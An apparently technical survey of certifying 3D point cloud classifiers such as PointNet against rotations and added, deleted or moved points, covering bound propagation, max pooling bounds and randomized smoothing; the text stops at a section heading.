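# Certified robustness of 3D point cloud models to rotations and to added, deleted or moved points

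## Point clouds, the networks that classify them, and what a certificate promises

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in three-dimensional space, each given by its coordinates and sometimes extra values, such as colour or the direction the surface faces. LiDAR scanners, which time the return of laser pulses, and depth cameras produce point clouds directly. Self-driving vehicles and robots use neural networks to decide what object a cloud shows. An attacker can often change the network's label by turning the object a few degrees or moving a few dozen points. A certificate is a proof that no change of a stated kind and size alters the network's prediction for one particular cloud. The first certificates for point cloud classifiers appeared in 2021.

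### PointNet and its successors

A list of N points can be ordered in N! ways, all describing the same object, so a classifier should give every ordering the same label. An ordinary network that takes the list as one long row of numbers does not. In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) trained such a network on common objects, and it labelled 24.2% of the test objects correctly. Sorting the points first raised the figure only to 45.0%. No rule for sorting points in space is stable, because a tiny shift can send a point to a distant place in the list.

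Their own network, PointNet, gets rid of the order by construction. A small network h, with the same weights for every point, turns each point's three coordinates into K numbers, called features (K is 1,024 in the standard version). Max pooling then keeps, for each feature, only the largest value that any point produced. Finally a classification head γ, an ordinary network with layers of 512 and 256 units, turns those K values into one score per category, and the highest score gives the label. In symbols:

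f(x₁, …, x_N) = γ( max { h(x₁), …, h(x_N) } )

Max pooling takes the largest value of each feature across all the points, so its output does not depend on their order. For example, if three points have feature values (2, 0), (1, 5) and (0, 3), max pooling returns (2, 5). Deleting the third point would not change this output, because that point supplies neither maximum. The points that supply the maxima form the critical set, which is important for attacks that delete points.

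This basic network reached 87.1% accuracy. Qi and colleagues raised it to 89.2% with two optional alignment modules called T-Nets, which are themselves miniature PointNets. The first reads the whole cloud and outputs a 3×3 matrix, and PointNet multiplies every point by that matrix before doing anything else, to try to bring all objects into a common pose. The second does the same to the features halfway through, with a 64×64 matrix. Existing verification tools cannot bound the output of T-Nets efficiently, so Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) left them out in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*. The "PointNet" in a certification result may therefore be slightly less accurate than the original.

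PointNet processes each point separately until the pooling step, so it misses local shape. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by applying PointNet to small neighbourhoods of points, then to groups of those neighbourhoods, and so on up to the whole cloud. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGCNN, which links each point to its nearest neighbours, computes features from the links, and recomputes the links at every layer.

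### Clean models and real scans

Most certification experiments use ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-aided designs in 40 categories such as chair and airplane, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. It comes from the ModelNet collection, which Wu, Song and colleagues (2014) introduced in *3D ShapeNets*. They gathered the designs from online libraries of 3D models and cleaned them by hand until each file held a single object. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points from the surface of each design and scale them to fit inside a sphere of radius 1.

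ScanObjectNN, introduced by Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019) in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, is messier. It contains 2,902 objects in 15 categories, taken from scans of real rooms. The objects have holes, hidden sides and, in most versions of the dataset, bits of the floor or desk still attached. DGCNN scores 92.2% on ModelNet40, but when Uy and colleagues trained it on ModelNet40 and tested it on the easiest version of ScanObjectNN, using the 11 categories that the datasets share, it scored 49.3%, the best of the six networks they tried. When trained on the real scans, it scored 86.2% on the easiest version and 78.1% on the hardest. A ModelNet40 certificate therefore applies to a classifier that would often be wrong on real scans even without an attack.

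*ShapeNet* (2015) is a repository of computer-aided designs. It is separate from ModelNet, although the paper that introduced ModelNet has a similar name. Its main use here is part segmentation, which means labelling each point with the part it belongs to, such as a chair's leg or a mug's handle. The part-labelled subset has 16,881 shapes in 16 categories, with 50 kinds of part.

Cloud size varies between experiments, so the same number of altered points can be a small or large share of the cloud. Thirty points are about 3% of a 1,024-point cloud but nearly half of a 64-point one, the size Lorenz and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

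### Three ways to change a cloud

A rotation moves every point in a cloud, but one to three angles determine where they all go. For example, rotating the cloud by an angle θ about the vertical axis sends each point (x, y, z) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z). Twisting, tapering and shearing are also determined by a few parameters. A proof of robustness to rotation only has to cover a range of values for those angles, even if the points move far.

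Under small shifts, every point can move a short distance independently of the others. Lorenz and colleagues allow each coordinate to change by at most 0.01, roughly 1% of the object's size. A proof must cover 3N coordinates, each varying independently over a tiny range. Such a certificate covers very little rotation, because a point at distance 1 from the axis moves 0.01 after a turn of about 0.6 degrees.

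An attacker may also add, delete or relocate a few points and leave the rest alone, with no limit on where the new points go. Against a LiDAR sensor this can mean firing laser pulses at it so that it records false points. The natural measure of such an attack is a count. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, define the perturbation size between a cloud P and its altered version P′ as

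d(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|

where |P| is the number of points in P and P ∩ P′ is the set of points that both clouds contain. For a cloud of five points, P = {a, b, c, d, e}, it works out as follows.

| Change | P′ | Size of the larger cloud | Points in common | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add f | {a, b, c, d, e, f} | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Delete e | {a, b, c, d} | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Move e to e′ | {a, b, c, d, e′} | 5 | 4 | 1 |
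| Delete a, move b to b′ and add f | {b′, c, d, e, f} | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The perturbation size in the last row is 2, not 3, because deleting a and adding f has the same result as moving a to f. The size does not depend on how far a point moves. A one-degree rotation moves every point that is not on the axis, so its perturbation size is nearly the number of points in the cloud, and a certificate for 50 altered points does not cover it.

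### Which rotations matter

Vehicles on a road may face any direction but tilt only slightly, with the slope, so a classifier there needs to withstand any rotation about the vertical axis (a z-rotation) together with small rotations about the other two. A robot's gripper can hold an object in any pose, so the relevant set is all three-dimensional rotations, called SO(3). In the manipulation system of *Learning Category-Level Manipulation Tasks from Point Clouds with Dynamic Graph CNNs* (2022), for example, the network receives the visible part of an object in the camera's coordinates, so the cloud turns whenever the camera or the object does.

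Researchers test robustness to rotation in settings named for the training rotations first and the test rotations second. *Learning SO(3) Equivariant Representations with Spherical CNNs* (2017) reports results for three such settings on ModelNet40. PointNet scored 89.2% under z/z, where training and test objects turn only about the vertical axis, and 83.6% under SO(3)/SO(3), where both turn freely. Under z/SO(3), where the network trains on upright objects and is tested on objects in any pose, PointNet scored 14.7% and PointNet++ scored 28.6%. So the T-Nets do not make PointNet invariant to pose. *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the three settings as the standard protocol.

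A z/SO(3) score is an average over random rotations, so a good score is not a certificate against an attacker who picks the worst one. Lorenz and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded 95% of the time with three-axis rotations of no more than 2.81 degrees per axis. Three-axis figures need care because the total rotation does not keep growing with the angle per axis. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026), a benchmark of ten networks, omits equal turns about all three axes from its statistics for this reason.

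### Counting certificates

Some certificates are deterministic, meaning that they are always right. Others are probabilistic because they rely on random samples, and they are wrong with a small probability that the user chooses, often 0.1% or less. Either kind certifies that the label of one input will stay the same under one set of changes, but not that the label is correct.

Two common summary figures are easy to confuse. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) defines certified accuracy for point edits as the share of all test clouds that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified perturbation size is at least r. The certified perturbation size is the largest number of added, deleted or modified points for which the proof holds. Certified ratio, which Lorenz and colleagues report, is the share of correctly classified clouds that have a certificate. If a classifier labels 80 of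 100 clouds correctly and 60 of those 80 have certificates, its certified accuracy is 60% and its certified ratio is 75%.

The gap can flatter a weak classifier. For shifts of up to 0.01 per coordinate on 2,048-point ModelNet40 clouds, Lorenz and colleagues obtained a certified ratio of 94.9% with a PointNet that was right on 77.4% of test objects. Multiplying the two gives a certified accuracy of about 73%. (The product is approximate, because they computed the ratio on 100 random test objects.)

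Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack within the stated set of changes. Every cloud it counts withstands all of those changes, and some clouds without a certificate may withstand them too, since a proof method can fail even when the prediction is stable. Accuracy under a known attack is an upper bound, because a cloud that survives that attack may fall to a stronger one. In the example above, if the best known attack flips 10 of the 80 correctly classified clouds, accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between 60% and 70%.

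Upper bounds of this kind often fall. DUP-Net, a defence that discards outlying points before classification, held up well until a later attack got past it. A certified defence can also look weaker than it is. Liu and colleagues found that an undefended PointNet under deletion attacks could score higher than the certified accuracy of their own defence. They concluded that existing deletion attacks were weak, which is sensible because PointNet's score is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound on the defence's.

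### Randomized smoothing, and where it stops

Randomized smoothing produces probabilistic certificates for almost any classifier, and it came to point clouds from image recognition. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier. They add random noise to every number in the input x, drawing it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let f label the noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often over many such copies. Let pA be the probability that f gives the top label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

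R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 means that 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28.

The proof is easiest with two labels, A and B. Shifting x by δ shifts the whole noise distribution by δ. Among all classifiers that answer A with probability pA around x, the one whose probability of answering A drops most answers A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and B on the other. After the shift, its probability of answering A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the general formula with pB = 1 − pA. Since the bound holds for the worst classifier, it also holds for f, whatever its internal structure. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from pA and pB alone.

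If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. For a point cloud, x is the row of all 3N coordinates, so R limits the combined movement of all points. One point could move by 0.64, or all 1,024 points could move by 0.02 each.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top label, then 100,000 more to find a value that pA exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If that value is not above one half, the method abstains. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on a small-image dataset and 110 seconds on the large ImageNet dataset. The number of samples also limits the certified radius, which is only about 4σ even when all 100,000 copies get the same label.

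Liu and colleagues convert the certified radius into a number of points by assuming that an attacker can move each altered point across the entire space, a distance of 2√3, or about 3.46, for ModelNet40. With σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 2, so the method cannot certify robustness to even one freely moved point.

The scheme cannot certify against added or deleted points. The proof compares noise around x with noise around x + δ, and both must have the same number of coordinates. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates and a cloud of 1,025 points has 3,075, so no δ leads from one to the other. Their noisy copies don't overlap either, because noise moves points without creating or removing any. PointNet accepts clouds of any size, so a base classifier could in principle label every 1,024-point cloud "chair" and every 1,025-point cloud "lamp". On the original cloud pA would be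 1, the best possible value, yet adding a single point would flip the label. Certifying against such edits requires random copies that both the original and the altered cloud could produce, such as small subsets of the points they share.

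## Checking a fixed network over a whole range of rotations

Testing a classifier on an object turned to every whole degree leaves the angles in between unchecked. Lorenz and colleagues built a program called 3DCertify that covers every angle in an interval at once. It works on an ordinary trained network without changing it. It first encloses all the positions that each point can reach as the object turns. It then carries the enclosure through the network layer by layer, which is called bound propagation, and checks whether the correct category keeps the highest score throughout the enclosure. If so, the certificate is deterministic. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the enclosure also contains clouds that no rotation produces, and the network may be failing only on those.

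### Enclosing the rotated points

Rotating a point by θ about the vertical axis changes its first coordinate from x to x cos θ − y sin θ, which is a curve in θ. Bound propagation works with straight lines, so 3DCertify needs one line that stays below the curve and another that stays above it. Taylor's theorem supplies both. If f is the curve and t is the midpoint of the interval of angles, then

f(θ) = f(t) + (θ − t) f′(t) + ½ (θ − t)² f″(ξ)

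for some unknown angle ξ between t and θ. The first two terms form a straight line. The last term, the remainder, measures how far the curve strays from that line. 3DCertify bounds the remainder with interval arithmetic, which means calculating with ranges instead of single numbers: [1, 2] + [−1, 3] = [0, 5], for example. Putting the whole range of angles in place of θ and ξ gives a smallest and a largest possible remainder. Adding these to the line gives the lower and upper bounds.

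For an interval centred on zero, the first coordinate becomes

x cos θ − y sin θ = x − yθ + R, where R = ½ θ² (−x cos ξ + y sin ξ)

Take the point (1, 1, 1) and rotations of up to 90 degrees either way, so that θ lies between −π/2 and π/2. Then cos ξ lies in [0, 1] and sin ξ in [−1, 1], so the bracket lies in [−1, 0] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 1]. Since θ² is at most 2.47, R lies between −2.47 and 1.23, and the bounds are

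1 − θ − 2.47 ≤ rotated x ≤ 1 − θ + 1.23

These bounds allow any value from −3.04 to 3.80. The true coordinate stays between −1 and 1.41, so the bounds are far too loose to be useful.

For the same point and rotations of at most 1 degree either way, θ² is at most 0.000305, cos ξ lies between 0.9998 and 1, and sin ξ lies within 0.0175 of zero. The bracket therefore lies between −1.0175 and −0.9824, and R lies between −0.000155 and 0. The gap between the two lines shrinks from 3.70 to about 0.000155, a factor of roughly 24,000. Making the interval 90 times narrower makes the largest θ² 8,100 times smaller, and the tighter range for the bracket accounts for the rest. The second coordinate has the same remainder bounds around the line 1 + θ, and the third does not change.

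Both lines depend on θ, which is the same for all the points. A simpler method would record only a range for each coordinate, such as 0.982 to 1.017 for the first. These ranges, called a box, allow one point to turn clockwise while its neighbour turns anticlockwise, which is impossible when the whole object rotates. Lorenz and colleagues tested boxes as a baseline and certified far fewer objects with them.

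The Taylor method, which Lorenz and colleagues call Taylor3D, works for any transformation with continuous second derivatives, including twisting, tapering, shearing and combinations of these with rotation. They compared it with DeepG3D, their extension of an earlier method for rotated images. DeepG3D samples angles and solves an optimisation problem for every coordinate of every point, to find lines close to the best possible. The two methods certified almost the same number of objects, but Taylor3D computed the bounds much faster. For a combined twist, taper and rotation of a 64-point cloud, Taylor3D took 65 milliseconds and DeepG3D took 65 seconds. For a z-rotation of a cloud of 300,000 points, Taylor3D took 0.1 seconds on one processor thread and DeepG3D took 25 minutes on 16 threads.

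Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this speed could make Taylor3D suitable for real-time use. But these times cover only computing the enclosure of the input. Carrying it through the network takes about a minute for a 64-point cloud.

### Carrying the bounds through the network

Most of a PointNet consists of weighted sums, which turn straight lines into other straight lines without adding any error. Between them are ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. If the input v to a ReLU can range from −1 to 3, its output has a kink at v = 0. DeepPoly, the existing verifier that 3DCertify uses for this step, encloses the output between the lines v and 0.75v + 0.75. Each enclosure adds a little slack, which builds up from layer to layer.

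Finally, for each rival category, the verifier computes a lower bound on the difference between the correct category's score and the rival's score. With 40 categories, there are 39 lower bounds. If all of them are positive over the whole interval of angles, no rotation in the interval can change the label.

### Splitting the range, and what it costs

Because the remainder shrinks with the square of the interval's width, 3DCertify divides a wide range into narrow pieces and certifies each one separately. The pieces cover every angle in the range, so the whole range is certified if, and only if, every piece passes.

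Lorenz and colleagues used pieces 2 degrees wide along each axis. For a rotation about three axes, the number of pieces is the product of the number of divisions along each axis. The shortest average running time they report for a 64-point cloud is 56 seconds, for one unsplit interval of ±3 degrees about the vertical axis. The table uses that time for every piece, so its totals are rough estimates for one object if the pieces run one after another.

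| Rotations covered | Pieces of 2° | Approximate time per object |
|---|---|---|
| ±60° about the vertical axis | 60 | 56 minutes |
| ±5° about each of three axes | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | 2 hours |
| Any angle about the vertical axis, ±5° about the other two | 180 × 5 × 5 = 4,500 | 3 days |
| All of SO(3) | 180 × 90 × 180 = 2,916,000 | 5 years |

The third row is roughly what a vehicle on a sloping road would need. Running the pieces in parallel would shorten all these times, but 2.9 million pieces per object in a robot's gripper is a lot even for a large cluster.

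Taylor3D certifies far fewer objects when the pieces are wider. For rotations about three axes, with the range left unsplit, it certified 73.9% of the correctly classified objects at ±1 degree per axis, but only 8.7% at ±1.5 degrees.

### Why max pooling loosens the bounds

A maximum is at least as large as each of its inputs, so any input gives a lower bound on the output of max pooling. An upper bound is harder to find. DeepPoly uses the highest value that any input could reach, which is a constant that does not vary with θ, so the link between the feature and the angle is lost at this layer.

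The problem grows with the size of the cloud. Earlier verifiers were designed for image networks, where a pooling unit compares a handful of values. In PointNet, a pooling unit compares one value per point, so there may be a thousand. Neighbouring points on a dense surface also tend to have similar feature values, so one point's value is rarely provably the largest over the whole interval.

Lorenz and colleagues first check whether one input is always larger than the others. If x₁ lies in [−1, −0.1] and x₂ in [0, 1], the maximum is simply x₂ and nothing is lost. Otherwise they compute the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every possible combination of inputs and output. Their example has x₁ in [−1, 0.25] and x₂ in [0, 1]. The upper surface of the hull consists of two planes:

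max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂

max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂

DeepPoly can use only one upper bound, so the method keeps the plane with the lower peak. This is the second plane, which reaches 1, while the first reaches 1.25. The old upper bound was the constant 1, whereas the new one limits the maximum to 0.25 when x₂ = 0. Averaged over the range of x₂, the gap between the lower bound x₂ and the upper bound falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

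The computation needed for a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a hull over a thousand points is infeasible. 3DCertify therefore pools in groups of up to ten and then pools the results. For 16 points, it finds the maximum of the first eight and of the last eight, and then the larger of those two. For 1,024 points in groups of eight, this takes four rounds. With group sizes of 4, 8 and 12, 3DCertify certified 93.5% of the 64-point clouds at ±3 degrees in each case, taking an average of 56, 76 and 119 seconds respectively. Larger groups took more than three hours per cloud.

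The new bound helps most on larger clouds but does not remove the problem. The next table gives certified ratios on ModelNet40 for z-rotations of ±3 degrees without splitting. Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate network for each cloud size.

| Points in the cloud | DeepPoly's constant bound | 3DCertify's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 32 | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% |
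| 128 | 72.2% | 81.1% |
| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% |

The fall from 97.5% to 37.1% probably comes more from the proof than from the networks. All of them were trained on randomly rotated objects, and there is no obvious reason why a network given more points should be less robust to a 3-degree rotation. Lorenz and colleagues also found that the average gap between the upper and lower bounds widened sharply after the max pooling layer. Splitting the range of rotations into narrower pieces should recover some of the loss at 1,024 points, but each piece also takes longer to check for a larger cloud.

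### What 3DCertify certified

The main rotation experiments used a PointNet without T-Nets and 100 random ModelNet40 test objects of 64 points each. The table shows certified ratios, with every range split into 2-degree pieces.

| Rotation | Boxes | Taylor3D | DeepG3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±20° about the vertical axis | 70.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| ±60° about the vertical axis | 54.3% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
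| ±5° about two axes | 6.5% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| ±10° about two axes | 3.3% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| ±2° about three axes | 1.1% | 69.6% | 72.8% |
| ±5° about three axes | 0.0% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

These percentages are all consistent with a total of 92 correctly classified objects. If that is the total, 95.7% is 88 objects and 58.7% is 54, so the certified accuracies on this sample are 88% and 54%. With so few objects, sampling error alone could move the 54% figure by about ten percentage points in either direction.

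Certifying rotations about the vertical axis looks nearly solved at this cloud size. Widening the range from ±20 to ±60 degrees lost the certificate for only one object, so certifying the full circle, split into 180 pieces, seems feasible for most objects. The three-axis result covers much smaller rotations, since turns of 5 degrees about each axis combine to at most about 9 degrees. Even in that range, two in five correctly classified objects have no certificate.

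The agreement between Taylor3D and DeepG3D suggests that most of the remaining slack comes from the network and not from the enclosure of the rotation. Results for shearing, which slides each point sideways in proportion to its height, support this. The shearing formula is linear in its parameters, so the Taylor remainder is zero, yet the certified ratio dropped from 93.5% to 70.7% when the shear limit rose from 0.02 to 0.03. Either the network fails on some very slightly sheared objects, or the later layers add enough slack to make the proof fail.

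### The attack that was supposed to set the limit

*On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes two attacks, one of which distorts the object as well as rotating it. The 95% success rate that Lorenz and colleagues cite for rotations of at most 2.81 degrees per axis is for this attack. The paper therefore does not support their conclusion that the attacked model could not be certified beyond such small angles.

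The first attack uses only rotations and needs only the network's outputs. It divides the range of the three angles into cells and repeatedly tries a random rotation from one cell. It keeps a running estimate of how often each cell produces a wrong label and uses these estimates to favour the most successful cells. The second attack starts from the best rotation the first one found. It then uses the network's gradients to adjust the 3×3 rotation matrix until the label changes, with a penalty for stretching or squeezing the object. The adjusted matrix is usually no longer a rotation.

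Zhao and colleagues ran both attacks on a PointNet trained on 2,048-point ModelNet40 clouds, allowing up to 100 tries per object for the first.

| Largest angle per axis | Rotation only | Rotation plus distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% |
| 5.6° | 18.0% | 98.2% |
| 2.81° | 5.5% | 95.5% |

The confusion probably started with the paper's abstract, which reports a success rate over 95% "within an imperceptible rotation range" without mentioning the distortion in the same sentence. At 2.81 degrees the distortion penalty averaged 0.29, which corresponds to stretching the object by up to 13% in some direction or squeezing it by up to 16%. A rotation certificate does not cover stretching or squeezing.

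An attack using only rotation left the label unchanged for 94.5% of correctly classified objects at 2.81 degrees and for 82% at 5.6 degrees. These are upper bounds on robustness. They come from a different network and cloud size than the 58.7% that 3DCertify certified at ±5 degrees, so the figures are not upper and lower bounds on the same quantity. A better verifier might still certify many more objects at small angles. At 11 degrees and above, the attack succeeds so often that ordinary networks have little robustness to certify.

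### Verifiers since 2021

3DCertify could not handle T-Nets, because they multiply the points by a matrix that they predict. Both the matrix and the points are uncertain, and the product of two uncertain numbers is a curved surface. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *3DVerifier*, enclosed that surface between two planes. If a lies between a₁ and a₂, and b lies between b₁ and b₂, then

a₁b + b₁a − a₁b₁ ≤ ab ≤ a₁b + b₂a − a₁b₂

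The left side follows from (a − a₁)(b − b₁) ≥ 0 and the right side from (a − a₁)(b₂ − b) ≥ 0. Mu and colleagues also saved time by expressing the result of the multiplication directly in terms of the input points, so that computing bounds for later layers does not require tracing back through every layer before the multiplication.

Their verifier was much faster than 3DCertify. On a nine-layer PointNet without T-Nets and with 64 points, one round of the search for the largest certifiable perturbation took 8 seconds, compared with 51 for 3DCertify. With 512 points, 3DCertify stopped after a few objects. On ten objects that it did finish, 3DCertify took 487 seconds per round and their verifier took 58. Their verifier took 24 seconds on a thirteen-layer PointNet with T-Nets and 64 points.

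Mu and colleagues certified only small independent shifts of the points, not rotations. They did not try replacing the shifts with Taylor bounds as input, though this is possible in principle. Their rule for max pooling is also wrong as printed. When no single input is guaranteed to be the largest, the rule bounds the maximum from above by the input with the highest upper limit. In the two-variable example from 3DCertify, that input is x₂. If x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0, the maximum is 0.25, but the rule gives an upper bound of 0. Unless the released code uses a different rule, its certificates for networks with max pooling are not proofs.

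Some of the certified shifts also look implausibly large. PointNets with T-Nets had average certified shifts of 0.11 to 0.55 per coordinate, compared with 0.015 or less for those without. If the clouds have the usual radius of 1, independent shifts of 0.55 could make a chair unrecognisable.

*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives a sound max pooling bound that needs no convex hull. The method, MaxLin, uses only the two inputs with the highest upper limits, xᵢ (between lᵢ and uᵢ) and xⱼ (at most uⱼ). Unless xᵢ is always the largest input, the upper bound is the straight line in xᵢ that rises from uⱼ at xᵢ = lᵢ to uᵢ at xᵢ = uᵢ. This line is never below xᵢ or uⱼ, and no other input exceeds uⱼ, so the bound holds for every input. In 3DCertify's example, it gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂, the same bound as the convex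 hull. The formula takes any number of inputs at once, so they don't need to be split into groups.

Xiao and colleagues tested MaxLin inside the 3DCertify program on 100 ModelNet40 objects, with shifts of up to 0.005 per coordinate. On 64-point clouds, MaxLin certified 47.7% of the correctly classified objects in an average of 37 seconds, while 3DCertify's own bound certified 40.7% in 96 seconds. On 256-point clouds, both certified only 4.5%, but MaxLin took 200 seconds and 3DCertify's bound took 495. They reported no rotation results for point clouds, although 3DCertify accepts rotations. A smaller project, *PCV* (2023), also computes enclosures of PointNet's possible outputs.

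Splitting the rotation range better may help more than tightening the bounds. 3DCertify cuts the range into equal pieces, even where larger pieces would do. α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose verifier, splits only the pieces whose bounds are inconclusive, then repeats. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on one graphics processor. The tutorial is about control systems, but the input range it splits is a box of a few variables, as is a range of three rotation angles. With batches of that size, the 2.9 million pieces for SO(3) would fit into a few hundred batches or fewer. A PointNet that processes hundreds of points per piece would need much more memory, so real batches would be smaller.

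All the point cloud verifiers above are for PointNet, which may be the wrong network to defend. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, rotation about the vertical axis disturbed PointNet more than the other four standard networks on ModelNet40, with a drift score of 0.259, against 0.066 for PointNet++ and 0.169 for DGCNN. PointNet++ should be easier to verify under rotation than DGCNN because it groups points by the distances between them. Rotation does not change these distances, so the verifier could treat the groups as fixed. DGCNN bases its later links on computed features, which can change as the object turns.

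No verifier can certify an ordinary network over all of SO(3) if the network misclassifies many rotated objects. When Zhao and colleagues allowed any rotation, one try changed PointNet's label for 92.7% of the correctly classified ModelNet40 objects, and ten tries raised this to 98.3%. They had trained that network with random rotations about the vertical axis only. Training on free rotations of every object made the rotation-only attack succeed less often, but average accuracy fell to 69.5%. When they rotated only 10% to 30% of the training objects, accuracy stayed near 90%, but the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time.

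## Certifying rotations by voting over randomly rotated copies

An ordinary network that mislabels some rotated copies of an object may still label most of them correctly. A smoothed classifier therefore rotates the input through many random angles, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. An attacker who rotates the object beforehand only shifts the range of angles that the copies cover, and a small shift changes few votes. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) introduced this kind of smoothing for images. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) and *3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to point clouds.

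### Turns about one axis add up

Turning a cloud about the vertical axis by α and then by ε is the same as turning it once by α + ε. Chu and colleagues call transformations with this property additive. Suppose the smoothed classifier turns each copy by an angle ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If an attacker has already turned the cloud by α, the copies' total angles centre on α instead of 0. Cohen and colleagues' proof then applies directly, with one angle in place of 3N coordinates, so the label stays the same as long as |α| is below the radius given by their formula. This radius is an angle, about 38° when σ = 30°, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. The number of points does not appear in the formula, because one angle moves them all.

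Successive rotations of a point cloud combine exactly into a single rotation, apart from rounding, because point coordinates can take any value. In an image, a rotated pixel rarely lands on the pixel grid, so the program has to interpolate, and two successive rotations blur the image more than one rotation does.

Chu and colleagues classify 1,000 randomly rotated copies of each object. Even if all 1,000 get the same label, they can conclude only that pA exceeds 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which limits the certified radius to about 2.46σ. Certifying every rotation up to 180° therefore requires a σ of at least 73°.

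Pérez and colleagues instead draw the angle uniformly between −λ and λ. Rotating the input by α shifts this interval by α, so a fraction |α|/(2λ) of it falls outside the original interval. The top label can lose at most that fraction of the votes and the runner-up can gain at most that fraction, so the label stays the same as long as |α| < λ(pA − pB). If λ is 180°, the interval is the full circle and angles that leave at one end re-enter at the other, so the vote shares are the same for every starting angle. The formula does not account for this and gives a radius of only 144° when pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1.

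### Results for the vertical axis

On 64-point ModelNet40 clouds, with PointNet as the base classifier and 99.9% confidence, TPC's certified accuracy was 84.2% for z-rotations within ±20° and 81.3% for all z-rotations. Replacing PointNet with CurveNet, a newer network that gathers features along sequences of points, raised the accuracy for all z-rotations to 85.4%. The same proof applies to both networks because it uses only the votes.

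Larger clouds do not weaken these certificates the way they weaken those from bound propagation. The table gives TPC's certified accuracy against all z-rotations. For 3DeformRS, it gives the certified ratio for z-rotations within ±3 degrees, on the networks that Lorenz and colleagues trained for 3DCertify.

| Points in the cloud | TPC, every z-rotation (certified accuracy) | 3DeformRS, ±3° (certified ratio) |
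|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73.6% | 98.8% |
| 32 | 79.3% | 97.6% |
| 64 | 81.3% | 97.8% |
| 128 | 81.8% | 100% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 100% |
| 512 | 84.6% | 97.8% |
| 1,024 | 83.8% | 100% |

Chu and colleagues attribute the rise to PointNets for larger clouds, which predict more accurately and so get larger vote shares. The last column is also evidence that loose bounds, not weak networks, caused most of the fall in 3DCertify's certified ratio on large clouds, because the networks, with the same weights, gave nearly every object a consistent label under random rotations.

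Pérez and colleagues also report an average certified radius, which is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against angle, so a misclassified object counts as zero. The figures below are in radians, for rotations about the z-axis of clouds of 1,024 points.

| Network | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 2.64 | 0.30 |
| PointNet++ | 1.45 | 0.38 |
| DGCNN | 1.29 | 0.32 |
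| CurveNet | 0.76 | 0.51 |

PointNet's radius of 2.64 radians (151 degrees) is close to its maximum of about 2.7, since the network labels 85.9% of the test objects correctly and no angle exceeds π. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, its radius was only 17 degrees. Pérez and colleagues attribute the difference to training with random z-rotations, which PointNet had on ModelNet40 but not on ScanObjectNN. This cannot be the whole explanation, because PointNet++ and DGCNN trained without rotations on both datasets and their radii still fell by about three quarters, compared with almost nine tenths for PointNet.

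A separate experiment gives better evidence for the effect of training. Pérez and colleagues retrained PointNet++ and DGCNN on ModelNet40 with one deformation at a time, and training with most of the deformations improved certified accuracy across the board. Training on twisted objects also made the networks more robust to rotation. Ordinary test accuracy changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

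These averages are slightly optimistic because, at each angle, Pérez and colleagues take the best certified accuracy over several values of λ. Each value defines a different classifier, and a deployed system can use only one.

### Turns about different axes do not

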